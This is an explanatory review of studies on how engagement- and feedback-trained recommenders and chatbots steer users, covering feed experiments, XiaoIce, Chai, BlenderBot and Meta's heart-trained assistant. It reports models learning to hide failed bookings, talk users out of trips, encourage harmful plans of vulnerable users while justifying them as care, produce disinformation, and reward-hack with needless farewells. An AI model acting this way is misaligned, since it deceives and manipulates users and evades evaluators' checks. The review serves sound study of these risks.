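Testing whether a recommender changes people requires experiments on people, because bots can only show what it offers. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), researchers moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. The chronological feeds showed them more political content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook, than Meta's algorithms had. Despite these changes, the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes.

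Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that this result depended on the direction of the switch, because the Meta experiment had turned the algorithm off for people who were already used to it. In 2023, they randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, turning the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. Turning it off for people who had been using the algorithmic feed had no comparable effect on their views.

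The accounts people followed help explain the asymmetry. After the algorithm was turned on, people were more likely to follow conservative activists, so their chronological feeds would have contained 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who later turns the algorithm off still follows those accounts and sees their posts. This explanation is not certain, because people who had chosen the chronological feed may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure.

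This is good evidence that a feed can change people, but weaker evidence that engagement ranking caused the change. Posts in X's algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, which suggests that the algorithm favored engaging material. But Gauthier and colleagues note that the algorithm's effects may also depend on the preferences of the platform's owner.

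Other researchers have used browser extensions to reorder people's feeds. Piccardi and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt about 2.5 degrees colder. Neither change had a significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes.

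Stray and colleagues ran a larger and longer test on Facebook, Reddit and X. They assigned 9,386 people to the ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives, which promoted material such as compassionate posts, reliable news, or political posts likely to interest both parties. Over six months, the alternatives together reduced an index of partisan hostility by 0.027 standard deviations. People given the alternatives spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences of the platforms, mainly in the groups whose feeds had added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

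The increase on X is a reason not to assume that a commercial algorithm has already found what best holds people's attention. A post may be common in a feed even though another would have earned more engagement. Similarly, a habit in a commercial assistant is not in itself evidence that the habit earns reward.

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from when researchers measured the effects. Milli and colleagues asked for reactions right after each tweet, while the Meta researchers asked about general attitudes weeks or months into their experiment. Piccardi and colleagues measured emotions both during and after theirs. In surveys inside the feed, people who saw more hostile posts were angrier and sadder by 4 to 5 points out of 100, but a survey after the experiment found no significant difference in either emotion. Warmth toward the other party still differed in that later survey.

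Results also depend on which outcome a study measures. X's algorithm changed opinions about policy without affecting hostility between parties, so a study that measured only hostility would have missed its effect. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that recommendations are less partisan than heavy partisans' own choices, while Milli and colleagues found that a ranking can select angrier posts than a chronological feed. These findings are compatible because the studies examined different platforms and used different baselines.

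### From feeds to conversations

A conversation gives a system more ways to steer than a feed does. Twitter's algorithm could show an angry tweet only if somebody had written one. An assistant writes its own replies, so it can add a personal question to almost any answer and word that question to suit the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender had to test different articles on a user to infer their politics, whereas an assistant can ask. A question also invites a response more directly than a post does.

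On the other hand, people usually tell an assistant what they want. Someone who opens X has made no particular request, so Milli and colleagues needed a chronological feed and ratings of individual tweets to judge what the algorithm had added. The tax-form user has asked a specific question, so a plain answer is an obvious baseline. Researchers could still collect ratings by asking her afterward whether she had wanted to be asked about coping.

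Counterfactual bots are harder to adapt to conversations. A bot can replay somebody's viewing history because the next video exists regardless of what YouTube recommends, but each message in a conversation responds to the one before. If an investigator removes the question about coping, the user's recorded reply about her marriage no longer makes sense, which is a problem for any test that replays chat logs.

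Gauthier and colleagues' result also matters for designing experiments on assistants. Suppose weeks of using an assistant that steers have led the tax-form user to bring up her marriage unprompted. If researchers then switched her to one that does not steer, she might keep raising the subject, and they could wrongly conclude that the first assistant had no effect. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations could make the habit last longer. Trials therefore need to include both new users and people already accustomed to the assistant.

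## Laboratory experiments: chatbots trained on sentiment, length and simulated ratings

Researchers at OpenAI once over-trained a language model on positive sentiment, and every story it wrote ended at a wedding party, no matter how it began. The model usually reached the wedding through a plausible plot turn, but at least once it cut a story short with a section break and started an unrelated one about a wedding. This account is second-hand and comes from *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous researcher Janus, which dates the episode to the years when the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI.

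Christiano replied to the post that the reward model measured sentiment poorly and probably rated weddings as positive with much more confidence than other happy events. A wedding was therefore the highest-scoring way to continue any story. Nobody had set out to reward weddings, and readers might have been just as pleased by a birth or a homecoming, but training responds to the reward model's scores, which favored weddings.

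The exponential formula shows how a rare ending could become nearly universal. Suppose one in a thousand of the starting model's stories ends at a wedding, and these stories score one point more than the rest. Training raises the share of weddings to about 0.7% if β, the weight on the penalty for departing from the starting model, is 0.5, and to about 96% if β is 0.1.

The model was continuing stories, so there was no user to accept or reject the change of topic to a wedding. The anecdote is therefore only an extreme example of a model learning to shift topics.

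The same post also shows how easy it is to misjudge the cause of a habit. Janus noticed that another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, kept giving stock answers. When asked whether bugs are real, it nearly always concluded that this was up to the individual to decide. When Janus rewrote the middle of an answer and let the model continue, it usually returned to the same conclusion. Janus first attributed this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, then learned from several sources that OpenAI had trained this model another way, and corrected the post. Editing a reply partway through is a good way to measure how strongly a model tends to return to one subject, but it can't show whether reward caused that tendency.

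### Rewarding users' good moods

In 2019, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues at MIT tried rewards of this kind on chatbots that talked with people. For *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, they put more than 40 small dialogue models online, collected 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a bot's response, and computed several rewards from the text. A bot earned reward when the user's messages were positive, when the user laughed (measured by counting "ha"s), when the user typed more words or stayed longer, and when its reply resembled what the user had said. It also earned reward for asking questions, however the user reacted. The researchers trained new bots on these conversations, then had 90 paid workers chat with the bots and rate them.

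One version, trained without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, asked a question on every turn and always used the maximum length, which produced lines such as "where did you say to me?" Bots trained with the penalty wrote more natural sentences, but their language became more polite, cheerful and supportive. One of them answered "hey, what's up?" by saying it was glad to see the user and "so happy that you're not alone", although the user had said nothing about being alone.

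The researchers had not rewarded supportive language directly. They noticed it afterward in all the models trained on users' reactions and devised measures to track it. They assumed that cheerful remarks had drawn positive responses in the original conversations. This is a plausible explanation for the reward gap, but they did not test it by comparing a cheerful and a neutral reply at the same point in a conversation.

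The researchers also trained bots on one reward at a time. The bot rewarded for users' positive sentiment received the highest total rating, 15.4 out of a possible 35, compared with 13.6 for the bot rewarded for conversation length. The margins of error overlap, so the ranking is uncertain. A bot trained on users' upvotes and downvotes scored 13.0, which they attributed to people voting too rarely to provide a good training signal.

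In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, a follow-up with about 45,000 usable pairs and 80 new raters, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) first checked which signals correlated with upvotes. Conversation length did not, so rewarding length would have pushed the bot in a different direction from rewarding votes.

The trained bots drew more positive sentiment and laughter from people than the model they had started from, but people rated them lower. The starting model's ratings totaled 16.0, while those of the two main versions trained with the penalty totaled 12.2 and 11.3. Ratings for diversity fell the most, and the trained bots did repeat themselves more in the transcripts. Jaques and colleagues suspected that the bots had narrowed their output to a few kinds of conversation that had earned high reward in a small dataset, which would be a mild form of the wedding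 problem.

Another bot in the follow-up earned reward for its own positive wording, regardless of the user's mood. Among the eight bots trained on a single reward, it drew the most positive reactions but received the lowest overall rating.

Because real people wrote these reactions, the two experiments provide some evidence that the bots both learned to shift their behavior and changed the conversations, at least in emotional tone. In one printed exchange, a bot wishes the user a great day and the user thanks it for being "very sweet". But people may return a compliment out of politeness, and the researchers did not track which subjects came up. The raters also had to complete a minimum number of turns, so the experiments cannot show whether people would choose to keep talking to a cheerful bot. The bots were far less capable than current assistants, so their bad grammar and repetitiveness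 might not recur.

### Rewarding replies, length and joy

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used a much larger dataset, Meta's release of conversations between the public and its chatbot BlenderBot. It covered August 2022 to January 2023 and contained 3.1 million messages from the bot and as many from people. The researchers judged each bot message by what the person did next. In one version, a message counted as good if the person replied at all. In others, the reply had to be long, positive in sentiment, or joyful.

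They trained a separate classifier to predict each signal from the conversation so far and the bot's message. For each message, they sampled 20 candidate replies from BlenderBot and used the classifier to rerank them. BlenderBot did not change, so any shift came from selecting among its replies.

Crowdworkers compared the selected replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones, and a language model checked the replies for several traits. The table's preference column shows the percentage of comparisons the selected reply won minus the percentage it lost.

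| How the system chose a reply | Preference over ordinary replies | Controversial | Unfriendly | Off-topic | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BlenderBot | – | 17% | 9% | 11.5% | 32.5% |
| Most probable reply, ignoring user signals | +3 | 16% | 7% | 13.5% | 43% |
| Person likely to reply | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 16% | 47.5% |
| Person likely to write 20 words or more | +12 | 17% | 12.5% | 15% | 46% |
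| Person likely to respond with joy, in 5 words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% | 12% | 49% |

Selecting for any reply made controversial messages more common without making the replies more popular, while selecting for joy halved the controversial messages. The systems in these two rows used the same chatbot and method and differed only in the signal, so comparing them is a clean test of how the signal affects what a chatbot says. Pang and colleagues suggest that the first system may have provoked people into responding once more, but this is a guess.

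Some of the differences are small. The percentages are all multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 replies per method. If so, the rise in unfriendly replies from 9% to 12.5% is only seven replies. The fall in controversial replies from 17% to 8.5% is more reliable, and selecting for positive sentiment lowered them almost as much, to 9.5%.

As the last column shows, every method in the table made BlenderBot seek information more often, including the one that ignored user signals and chose the most probable reply. Rewarding joy therefore can't account for all of the rise from 32.5% to 49%.

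Off-topic questions are closer to the tax-form example. They made up 3% of ordinary replies and 4% of those chosen for probability, but 8% when the system selected for joy or for replies of at least five words. The researchers thought the system might be using slightly irrelevant questions to keep people engaged. With 200 replies per method, the increase from 3% to 8% would be from 6 questions to 16, which is suggestive but rests on few cases.

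Pang and colleagues note that avoiding controversy could keep people from discussing serious matters, such as injustice or misfortunes in daily life. If someone wants to talk about losing a job, a system that picks the reply most likely to bring joy may lead them to a lighter subject. The behavior checks would record fewer controversial replies but would not measure the change of subject.

The classifiers learned from past conversations, so they could also have attributed a long reply to the remark before it when a talkative person would have written one anyway. Nobody sent the selected replies to the people in those conversations, so the experiment could not rule this out or show that the replies changed any conversation. Meta researchers later ran a live test with users, using heart reactions as the signal.

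The researchers had also hoped to reward the total number of messages or words a person would go on to write. Rewarding the whole conversation creates a stronger incentive to steer, but they could not train a classifier that predicted either total well from a single reply in this dataset.

### Talking users out of a failed booking

Williams and colleagues trained a model over many rounds on feedback from simulated users. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and another language model rated its replies on a 1-to-10 scale from the user's point of view. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on both groups and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

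Most runs produced one conversation from each opening message. The replies whose ratings were compared therefore went to different users with different problems, without the protection of comparing replies to the same prompt.

The researchers used four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy-talk, a user describes a temptation, such as gambling, violence or theft, and rates the assistant highly for encouraging it.
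- In action-advice, a user is unsure whether to try something harmful. Users who go ahead have a good experience, which can raise their later ratings.
- In political-questions, a user asks about a contested issue and likes to hear agreement.
- In booking-assistance, the user wants a ticket and the booking fails out of sight, as described earlier.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds in all four settings, although the original model had mostly behaved well. The researchers found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. But only the booking conversations involve much steering. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the model learns to endorse what the user already wants or believes, and in action-advice it learns to persuade.

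The booking conversations also show why a reward can favor steering even when users have no preference between subjects. The simulated users didn't enjoy talking about the weather in New York more than about tickets. Raising doubts about the trip earned more reward only because it let the assistant avoid mentioning an error. An investigator who looked only for popular topics would miss this difference in reward.

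These conversations lasted one or two turns. In exploratory runs, the researchers extended the horizon to as many as ten steps, expecting this to make manipulation worse. Training became unstable, and harmful behavior did not increase significantly over the shorter runs. They attribute this to a weak training method and expect better methods to change the result. For now, the experiment provides evidence that models learn steering that earns reward within a turn or two, but leaves open whether they would learn strategies that take longer to earn it.

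### When only a few users reward it

In the main therapy-talk experiment, every user rewarded harmful encouragement, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore split the users into two groups. One group rewarded harmful encouragement, and notes supplied with their messages described them as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Users in the other group were independent and preferred sound advice. Even when the first group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while treating almost everyone else properly.

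Describing someone as gullible makes the target easy to identify, so the researchers tried other clues. In one test, users differed only in their favorite color, which was red for exploitable users and blue for the others. The model learned this distinction faster than the one based on gullibility, perhaps because its safety training made it more careful with people described as vulnerable. In another test, the opening messages were identical, so the model had to infer the type of user during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with other users. In each test, half the users were exploitable, so neither shows that a model could make the same distinctions when only one user in fifty is exploitable.

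Averages can hide steering that targets only some users. Suppose an assistant asks an intrusive personal question only when a user's messages suggest loneliness. Most people with tax questions would get a plain answer, and a survey of ordinary conversations might find almost no steering.

The model's reasoning would not necessarily reveal the habit either. When the researchers asked a trained model to think in a private scratchpad before answering, it almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. The researchers did not train on the scratchpad, so the model was not rewarded for writing these justifications. An investigator asking whether an assistant brought up stress out of care or because of reward could therefore get the same answer in both cases.

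### The objection that the users were built to be exploited

A skeptic can say that the models learned to exploit users because the researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable. The simulated therapy patients rewarded what their instructions told them to reward. The booking tool always failed, and the conversation ended before any user could find out at the airport that they had no ticket. Williams and colleagues themselves call it unrealistic that a harmful choice in action-advice leads to better ratings later.

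The researchers reply that the experiments were meant to show that such behavior can arise in plausible settings, not to measure how often it does. If 2% of users are enough to produce it, the simulated users need to resemble only a small minority of the public. The researchers also give reasons to expect imperfect feedback from real people: some users like having their views confirmed, some rate a reply before its consequences become clear, and most cannot see what an assistant does with its tools. They did not run the experiment on real users because of the cost and the ethical problems, but they cite work by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead evaluators about factual and coding questions.

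This reply is convincing only as an argument that the behavior is possible. Some people reward assistants for bad advice, and the favorite-color test weakens the objection that the model needed an obvious label. The booking result doesn't depend on gullible users, since anyone who can't see that a tool call failed may be annoyed by an error message and pleased by an apparent success.

The reply is weaker on how likely the behavior is in a real product. The exploitable 2% received instructions that made their preferences consistent, and every conversation got a rating that the system could use for selection. Real feedback is sparse and noisy. When Jaques and colleagues asked paid participants to vote on a bot's messages, they got too few votes to train it well. A small group of users might leave too little feedback for a model to learn from, although a company with hundreds of millions of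 users would get many more examples even from a small share of them. It is also uncertain how closely simulated users resemble real ones.

### Why safety data and filters fell short

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to keep the benefits of user feedback without the harm. They first mixed safety data, public collections of good and bad replies to other prompts, into the training examples. Harmful behavior fell only a little, even when safety data made up 75% of the examples. In therapy-talk, the mixture improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity but left most of the harmful behavior in place, probably because the model could learn to behave well on prompts like those in the safety data while still encouraging the users who rewarded encouragement.

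The other remedy was to filter the conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which vetoed harmful ones before they could serve as positive examples. The researchers tried versions with a plain instruction, a list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cutoff. They also tried using the vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was best in every case.

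The filter failed in two ways. In therapy-talk and political-questions, it recognized most of the harmful conversations, and those that passed were much milder. The model still went on to produce harmful replies consistently. Even with the worst examples removed from training, it had apparently learned from the borderline ones that moving in a certain direction earned better ratings, and it continued past the point where the filter would have stopped it.

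In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from claiming that a failed booking had gone through, but the model then learned to discourage users from booking. The filter let many of these replies through, even though it had access to the failed tool call and its instructions described hiding an error as deception. A reply that asks whether someone really wants to travel in bad weather can sound considerate and may contain nothing false.

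This second failure is more worrying for steering, because a filter designed to detect lies or dangerous advice is unlikely to reject a polite change of subject. If the filter blocks more obvious ways of earning a good rating, training may make such changes more common. To catch them, a filter would have to identify what the user wanted and check whether the reply moved them away from it.

### Winning over an audience

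In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used feedback from a simulated audience to train two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Both models are small and have publicly available weights. The model being trained wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story. GPT-4o-mini played twenty audience members with different biographies, who each commented and chose one message. One training method made the model more likely to write the message the majority chose. A second method also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

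Every message had an assigned subject, so this experiment isolates changes in tone and content from changes of topic. The changes were clearest in the campaign statements, where the share containing populist rhetoric rose from 26.7% to about 30% for Qwen and from 23.0% to between 24% and 25% for Llama. In one example, the untrained model praised a candidate as a "powerful defender of our Constitution". Given the same biography after training, the model set voters against an enemy by writing about "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution".

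Results for disinformation were less consistent. Under the second method, the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, and its posts won 57.5% of contests against the untrained model's. Llama's posts also became more popular, winning 52.4% of their contests, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

The paper's summary makes the relationship look stronger than it is. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods, and the one that raised sales by 6.3% increased deception by 5.7%. The summary's election figures also combine one model's gain in votes with the other's increase in disinformation and populism. The percentages for harm are relative increases, so the 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing is a rise from 2.3% to 2.6% of pitches.

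El and Zou repeated the training with an audience described by age, income and other demographic facts instead of by biography. Populist rhetoric increased again, by a relative 19% on average, and misleading sales claims increased by 18%. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and posts encouraging harmful behavior became slightly less common. Some of what the models learned therefore depended on who was judging, but populist rhetoric increased with both models and both audiences.

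They also tested one of the trained models on people. Participants chose between product descriptions written by Llama before and after training, and preferred the later version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The simulated audience had preferred it by almost the same margin. This is good evidence that a model can learn from simulated customers what appeals to real ones, at least in sales pitches. The researchers did not run the same check for campaign statements or social media posts. They suggest that real people might penalize invented facts because they can draw on outside knowledge. That knowledge would do less to stop a model from adopting a different emotional tone, such as an angrier one, because readers can't fact-check tone.

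## Live systems tuned on engagement and user reactions

A company that runs a popular chatbot can test two versions on thousands of real users instead of simulated ones, and see which version they talk to for longer, rate more highly or come back to. Companies were already doing this well before ChatGPT, and at least one early system had a component used only to change the subject.

### Changing the subject by design

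Microsoft released XiaoIce, a chatbot with the persona of an 18-year-old girl, in China in 2014. By 2018 it had 660 million users in five countries. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that the chatbot's designers aimed to maximize the number of turns in each session. The first version averaged 5 turns and the sixth averaged 23. Conversations between people averaged 9 in the designers' own user study.

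They knew that a bot can lengthen a chat with tricks such as answering "I don't understand, what do you mean?", so they averaged the measure over one to six months, expecting people to abandon a bot that did this. The longer period guards against tricks that users tire of, but not against a habit that keeps people talking for months because they have come to depend on the bot.

At every turn, a classifier in XiaoIce's "topic manager" determined whether to change the subject. The triggers were signs that the conversation was flagging, such as a user sending only "OK" or "go on", or XiaoIce giving a reply that added nothing new. A second model then ranked possible new topics from a database that the designers had collected from internet forums and social networks. Topics ranked higher if they were fresh, popular, related to the conversation and suited to the user's profile. Topics that users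 had accepted more often in the past also ranked higher, so they were more likely to come up again.

The designers trained both models on 50,000 conversations with hand-labeled topics. In a one-month A/B test, adding the topic manager lengthened ordinary chats by half a turn, which suggests that a component that changes the subject can affect real conversations, at least slightly. XiaoIce's designers decided when it should change the subject, much as Yun and colleagues chose Day's goals. Only the acceptance rates drew on users' reactions.

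In a conversation published by Zhou and colleagues, a user says he is going to bed. XiaoIce tells him to go ahead and adds that it will be dreaming about its idol, a singer. He asks about the singer, XiaoIce offers to play him a song, and they are still talking eight turns later. The designers say XiaoIce brought up the song after detecting that he was about to end the conversation. XiaoIce was steering him to keep talking, although he liked the song enough to save it.

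The same aim shaped how XiaoIce chose its ordinary replies. A ranking model, trained on replies that people had scored from 0 to 2, picked from a pool of candidates. A 0 meant the reply was likely to end the conversation, and a 2 meant it was empathetic, suited the persona and was likely to keep the conversation going. For a user with a stomach ache, for example, asking whether they had been drinking hot water scored 1, while "Come and talk to me, just distract yourself" scored 2. The ranking model could learn to favor invitations to keep talking because people had given such replies high scores.

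XiaoIce's designers replaced human labels for comments on users' photos with a count of how often users had followed up on each comment. This is the closest the system came to learning directly from users' reactions. Photo comments doubled the number of turns in conversations that contained images, but the test covered the whole feature, so it can't show how much the choice of labels contributed.

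Shum, He and Li (2018), in *From Eliza to XiaoIce*, report that users credited the chatbot XiaoIce with giving them a more positive outlook and a sense of belonging. The longest text conversation on record had lasted more than 29 hours. The designers worried that people might become addicted, so they ended sessions after 30 minutes to force a break. XiaoIce could also suggest sleep to someone who started a long chat at 2 a.m., although another component could keep users up.

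Microsoft researchers also tried to train an agent to choose the subject instead of designing that choice themselves. In *IEC*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues built an agent that had to discover which of ten topics a simulated user liked without asking outright. They trained one version to spend as many of its turns as possible on the user's favorite topic. The simulated user dropped any other topic after the agent had raised it three times, and left if the agent was dull. An agent trained this way learns to steer toward something the user already likes. A developer would have to infer real users' interests from signals such as how long they stay, and training on those signals could also reward an agent for holding their attention in other ways.

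### User scores in the Alexa Prize

In 2017, Amazon let owners of its Echo speakers talk to chatbots built by university teams for the Alexa Prize competition. At the end of a conversation, the device asked the user for a score from 1 to 5. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar et al., 2017) describes MILABOT, the entry from Montreal.

MILABOT combined 22 programs that each proposed a reply. After a user mentioned having two rabbits, the candidates included a fact about rabbits, "Hurrah! Two is a good number of rabbits", and "Do you believe in love at first sight?" Some replies, such as the answer to a question about the bot's name, took priority automatically. Otherwise, a neural network scored the candidates, and MILABOT usually sent the one with the highest score. Choosing a reply therefore often meant choosing whether to stay on the subject or change it.

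The team trained this network in several ways. One version learned from users' scores for a few thousand earlier conversations, and a reply earned no reward if the user's next message was negative. This version came to prefer safe, generic replies. Another version trained in a simulation, where its reward was a prediction of how appropriate crowdworkers would find each reply. It offered more facts and more opening questions, which the researchers thought might be a strategy for keeping control of the conversation.

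In the first live test, the version trained in simulation scored 3.15 on average and the version trained on user scores got 2.86. In two later tests, the simulation-trained version scored 2.92 against 3.06 and then 3.06 against 3.03, and neither difference was statistically significant. The version trained on user scores had the longest conversations in the first test, at about 38 messages, but its users also sent slightly more negative messages than users of the simulation-trained version did. Serban and colleagues suspected that some of the extra length came from frustrated people repeating themselves.

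The first test also produced a rare measurement of how the subject of a conversation affects its reward. One of the 22 programs opened conversations with a question picked at random from a list of 40. For the two best versions of MILABOT, conversations in which it asked about animals, food or films averaged 3.17, while those in which it asked about news or politics averaged 2.91. Picking the question at random avoids much of the usual problem that different kinds of people bring up different subjects.

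The gap may still be due to chance. About 400 people rated these two versions, roughly ten for each opening question, and individual scores typically varied by about 1.4 points. The researchers also grouped the questions after seeing which ones did well, which tends to exaggerate differences. They noticed that many users seemed to be children on summer holiday, who might well prefer talking about pets to talking about politics. If so, a bot that learned to bring up pets in July would have adapted to an audience that began to change when school started.

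Nobody trained the opening questions to follow this gap. The team had edited some of MILABOT's replies by hand to encourage talk of news, politics and films, and two of those three subjects turned out to score poorly. A bot may therefore keep returning to a subject because its designers guessed that people would like it, even when users rate that subject poorly.

### Choosing the reply that keeps people talking

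On the app Chai, people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with the open model GPT-J and tuned it on novels, because tuning on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. They then used a much smaller reward model to choose among four replies to each message, a method called sample and rerank, rather than training GPT-J further on engagement. Pang and colleagues had done much the same with BlenderBot, but on Chai the chosen replies went to real users.

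The reward model learned from what people did after each reply. In one set of labels, a reply counted as a success if the user then sent at least a certain number of messages, usually one or two. In another, it counted as a success unless the user pressed a button to have it rewritten. A third set used star ratings.

The researchers then randomly assigned new users to the plain chatbot or to one of three reward models and followed them for 30 days. The table gives the change relative to the plain chatbot.

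| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a rewrite | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The signal that lengthened conversations the most had the smallest benefit for retention. The signal predicting whether people would ask for a rewrite barely lengthened conversations but doubled the gain in returning users. Developers who want people to come back therefore have some reason not to reward length alone.

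The abstract reports that conversations were up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30% in tests on groups of 10,000 new users. The retention figure matches the table, but the largest increase in length in the body of the paper is 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different chatbot. With the original chatbot, the selection step made conversations up to 51% longer, which is still a substantial effect.

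Irvine and colleagues do not report which topics or tones produced the gain. The reward model may have picked better-written replies, which would be a better product for people who came to be entertained, or it may have picked cliffhangers, flirtation or questions. Factors unrelated to what a bot writes also affect conversation length. Adding a one-second delay to each reply shortened conversations by 3%.

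The subject of a conversation may have affected how the reward model scored replies. Suppose a reply counts as a success when at least two more messages follow it. In a conversation with 50 replies from the bot, 48 are successes, while in a conversation with 4 replies, only 2 are. For subjects that tend to come up in long conversations, the training data therefore contains mostly successes. If romantic chats run long, as they did in the logs behind *Characterizing Delusional Spirals*, the reward model could learn to score romantic replies highly, even when they answer an ordinary message. Chai released the conversations and models, so other researchers could test this by checking which replies the reward model scores higher.

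The researchers also left conversations with more than 100 messages out of their measure of length, because a few very long ones can distort the average. On one day in October 2022, half of Chai's conversations had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. The limit makes the results more stable, but they can't show whether the reward model made very long conversations longer, where steering toward continuation would matter most.

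Chai's tests show that choosing replies by an engagement signal changes how long real people talk and how many return, but not what changed in the replies to make conversations longer.

Nextdoor, a social network for neighbors, sends its users emails that each feature one post. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward model trained on clicks to choose between a subject line written by ChatGPT and the first few words of the post. For a health alert, it chose the post's more urgent-sounding opening words over ChatGPT's accurate summary. The system raised visits by 1% and weekly active users by 0.4%. The topic of each email was already fixed, so the reward model could affect only how the subject line presented it. One example can't show that the model usually favored urgency, but a chatbot's reward model could make the same kind of choice at every turn.

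### Meta's experiment with hearts

Meta has published a much fuller account of what happened when it trained an assistant on user reactions. Meta AI users can press and hold a message to give it a heart, but they do so for only about one message in a thousand. Han and colleagues found that the hearts clustered in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing.

They also considered thumbs up and thumbs down, but preferred hearts partly because hearts best predicted who would return. If the share of messages that a new user hearted on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user would still be active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs up. These are correlations, adjusted for a few things such as how many messages the person sent. People who already like an assistant may both give more hearts and return more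 often, so a model that earns more hearts will not necessarily make users more likely to return.

The researchers trained a reward model on a million messages to predict whether a message would get a heart. They raised the share of hearted messages to 10% so that the model had enough examples of them. The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it marked down some correct refusals because people rarely give refusals a heart. But it predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chat model, its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that each version had produced in live tests.

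Because its predictions were this accurate, they also suggested that Meta could use it to score each new model in advance and hold back any that was likely to earn fewer hearts, alongside checks on safety and helpfulness. Hearts could then influence the assistant even if nobody trained it on them.

For the main experiment, the researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The model wrote four replies to each prompt, and the researchers trained it on the one with the highest weighted score, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. They then randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

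| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million prompts | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | 0.72% | 1.53 | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | 2.0% | 1.46 | 12.8% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | 2.8% | 1.28 | 12.7% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and by 28% with the larger. The 9.7% increase is uncertain because its 95% confidence interval runs from less than 1% to about 19%, and the true interval is probably wider. The researchers calculated it as though every prompt were independent, but they assigned users rather than prompts to test groups, and a person who likes giving hearts may give several. The 28% increase is much less likely to be due to chance.

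The models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, although their replies stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. These increases show where people liked the new manner, but Han and colleagues did not report whether more conversations turned to those subjects.

The helpfulness score fell by 4% with the smaller weight on hearts and by 16% with the larger one. These scores come from another reward model and have no natural zero, so they show that helpfulness fell as the weight rose, but not what share of answers got worse. Safety violations, measured on a separate set of prompts, rose by a little over a percentage point with either weight.

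### Why the model learned to say goodbye

Training on hearts made the model more likely to end conversations, which the researchers had not wanted. As the table shows, the version with the largest weight on hearts used the word "bye" in almost four times as many replies as the version trained without hearts. Both versions trained on hearts also ended about half as many replies with a follow-up question.

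Users often give a heart as a parting gesture, much as they might end a text to a friend. In the training data, messages that contained "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The reward model learned that farewells attract hearts, and the assistant then learned to write farewells, even when the user had shown no sign of leaving. One person typed gibberish several times and then "ok", and the assistant said goodbye each time.

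The researchers call this reward hacking and found it only in the version with the larger weight, but one of their own examples suggests that it had already begun at the smaller weight. In that example, a user greets the assistant. The original model says hello and asks how it can help. The version trained on hearts with the smaller weight says hello, adds that it was nice chatting, and wishes the user a wonderful day. The researchers note that this kind of response feels like reward hacking.

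Users also often reacted with hearts when talking about bonding with the AI. But training compared four replies to the same prompt, so a popular subject in the prompt gave no reply an advantage over the others. A farewell could give a reply an advantage, because the model can add one to almost any reply.

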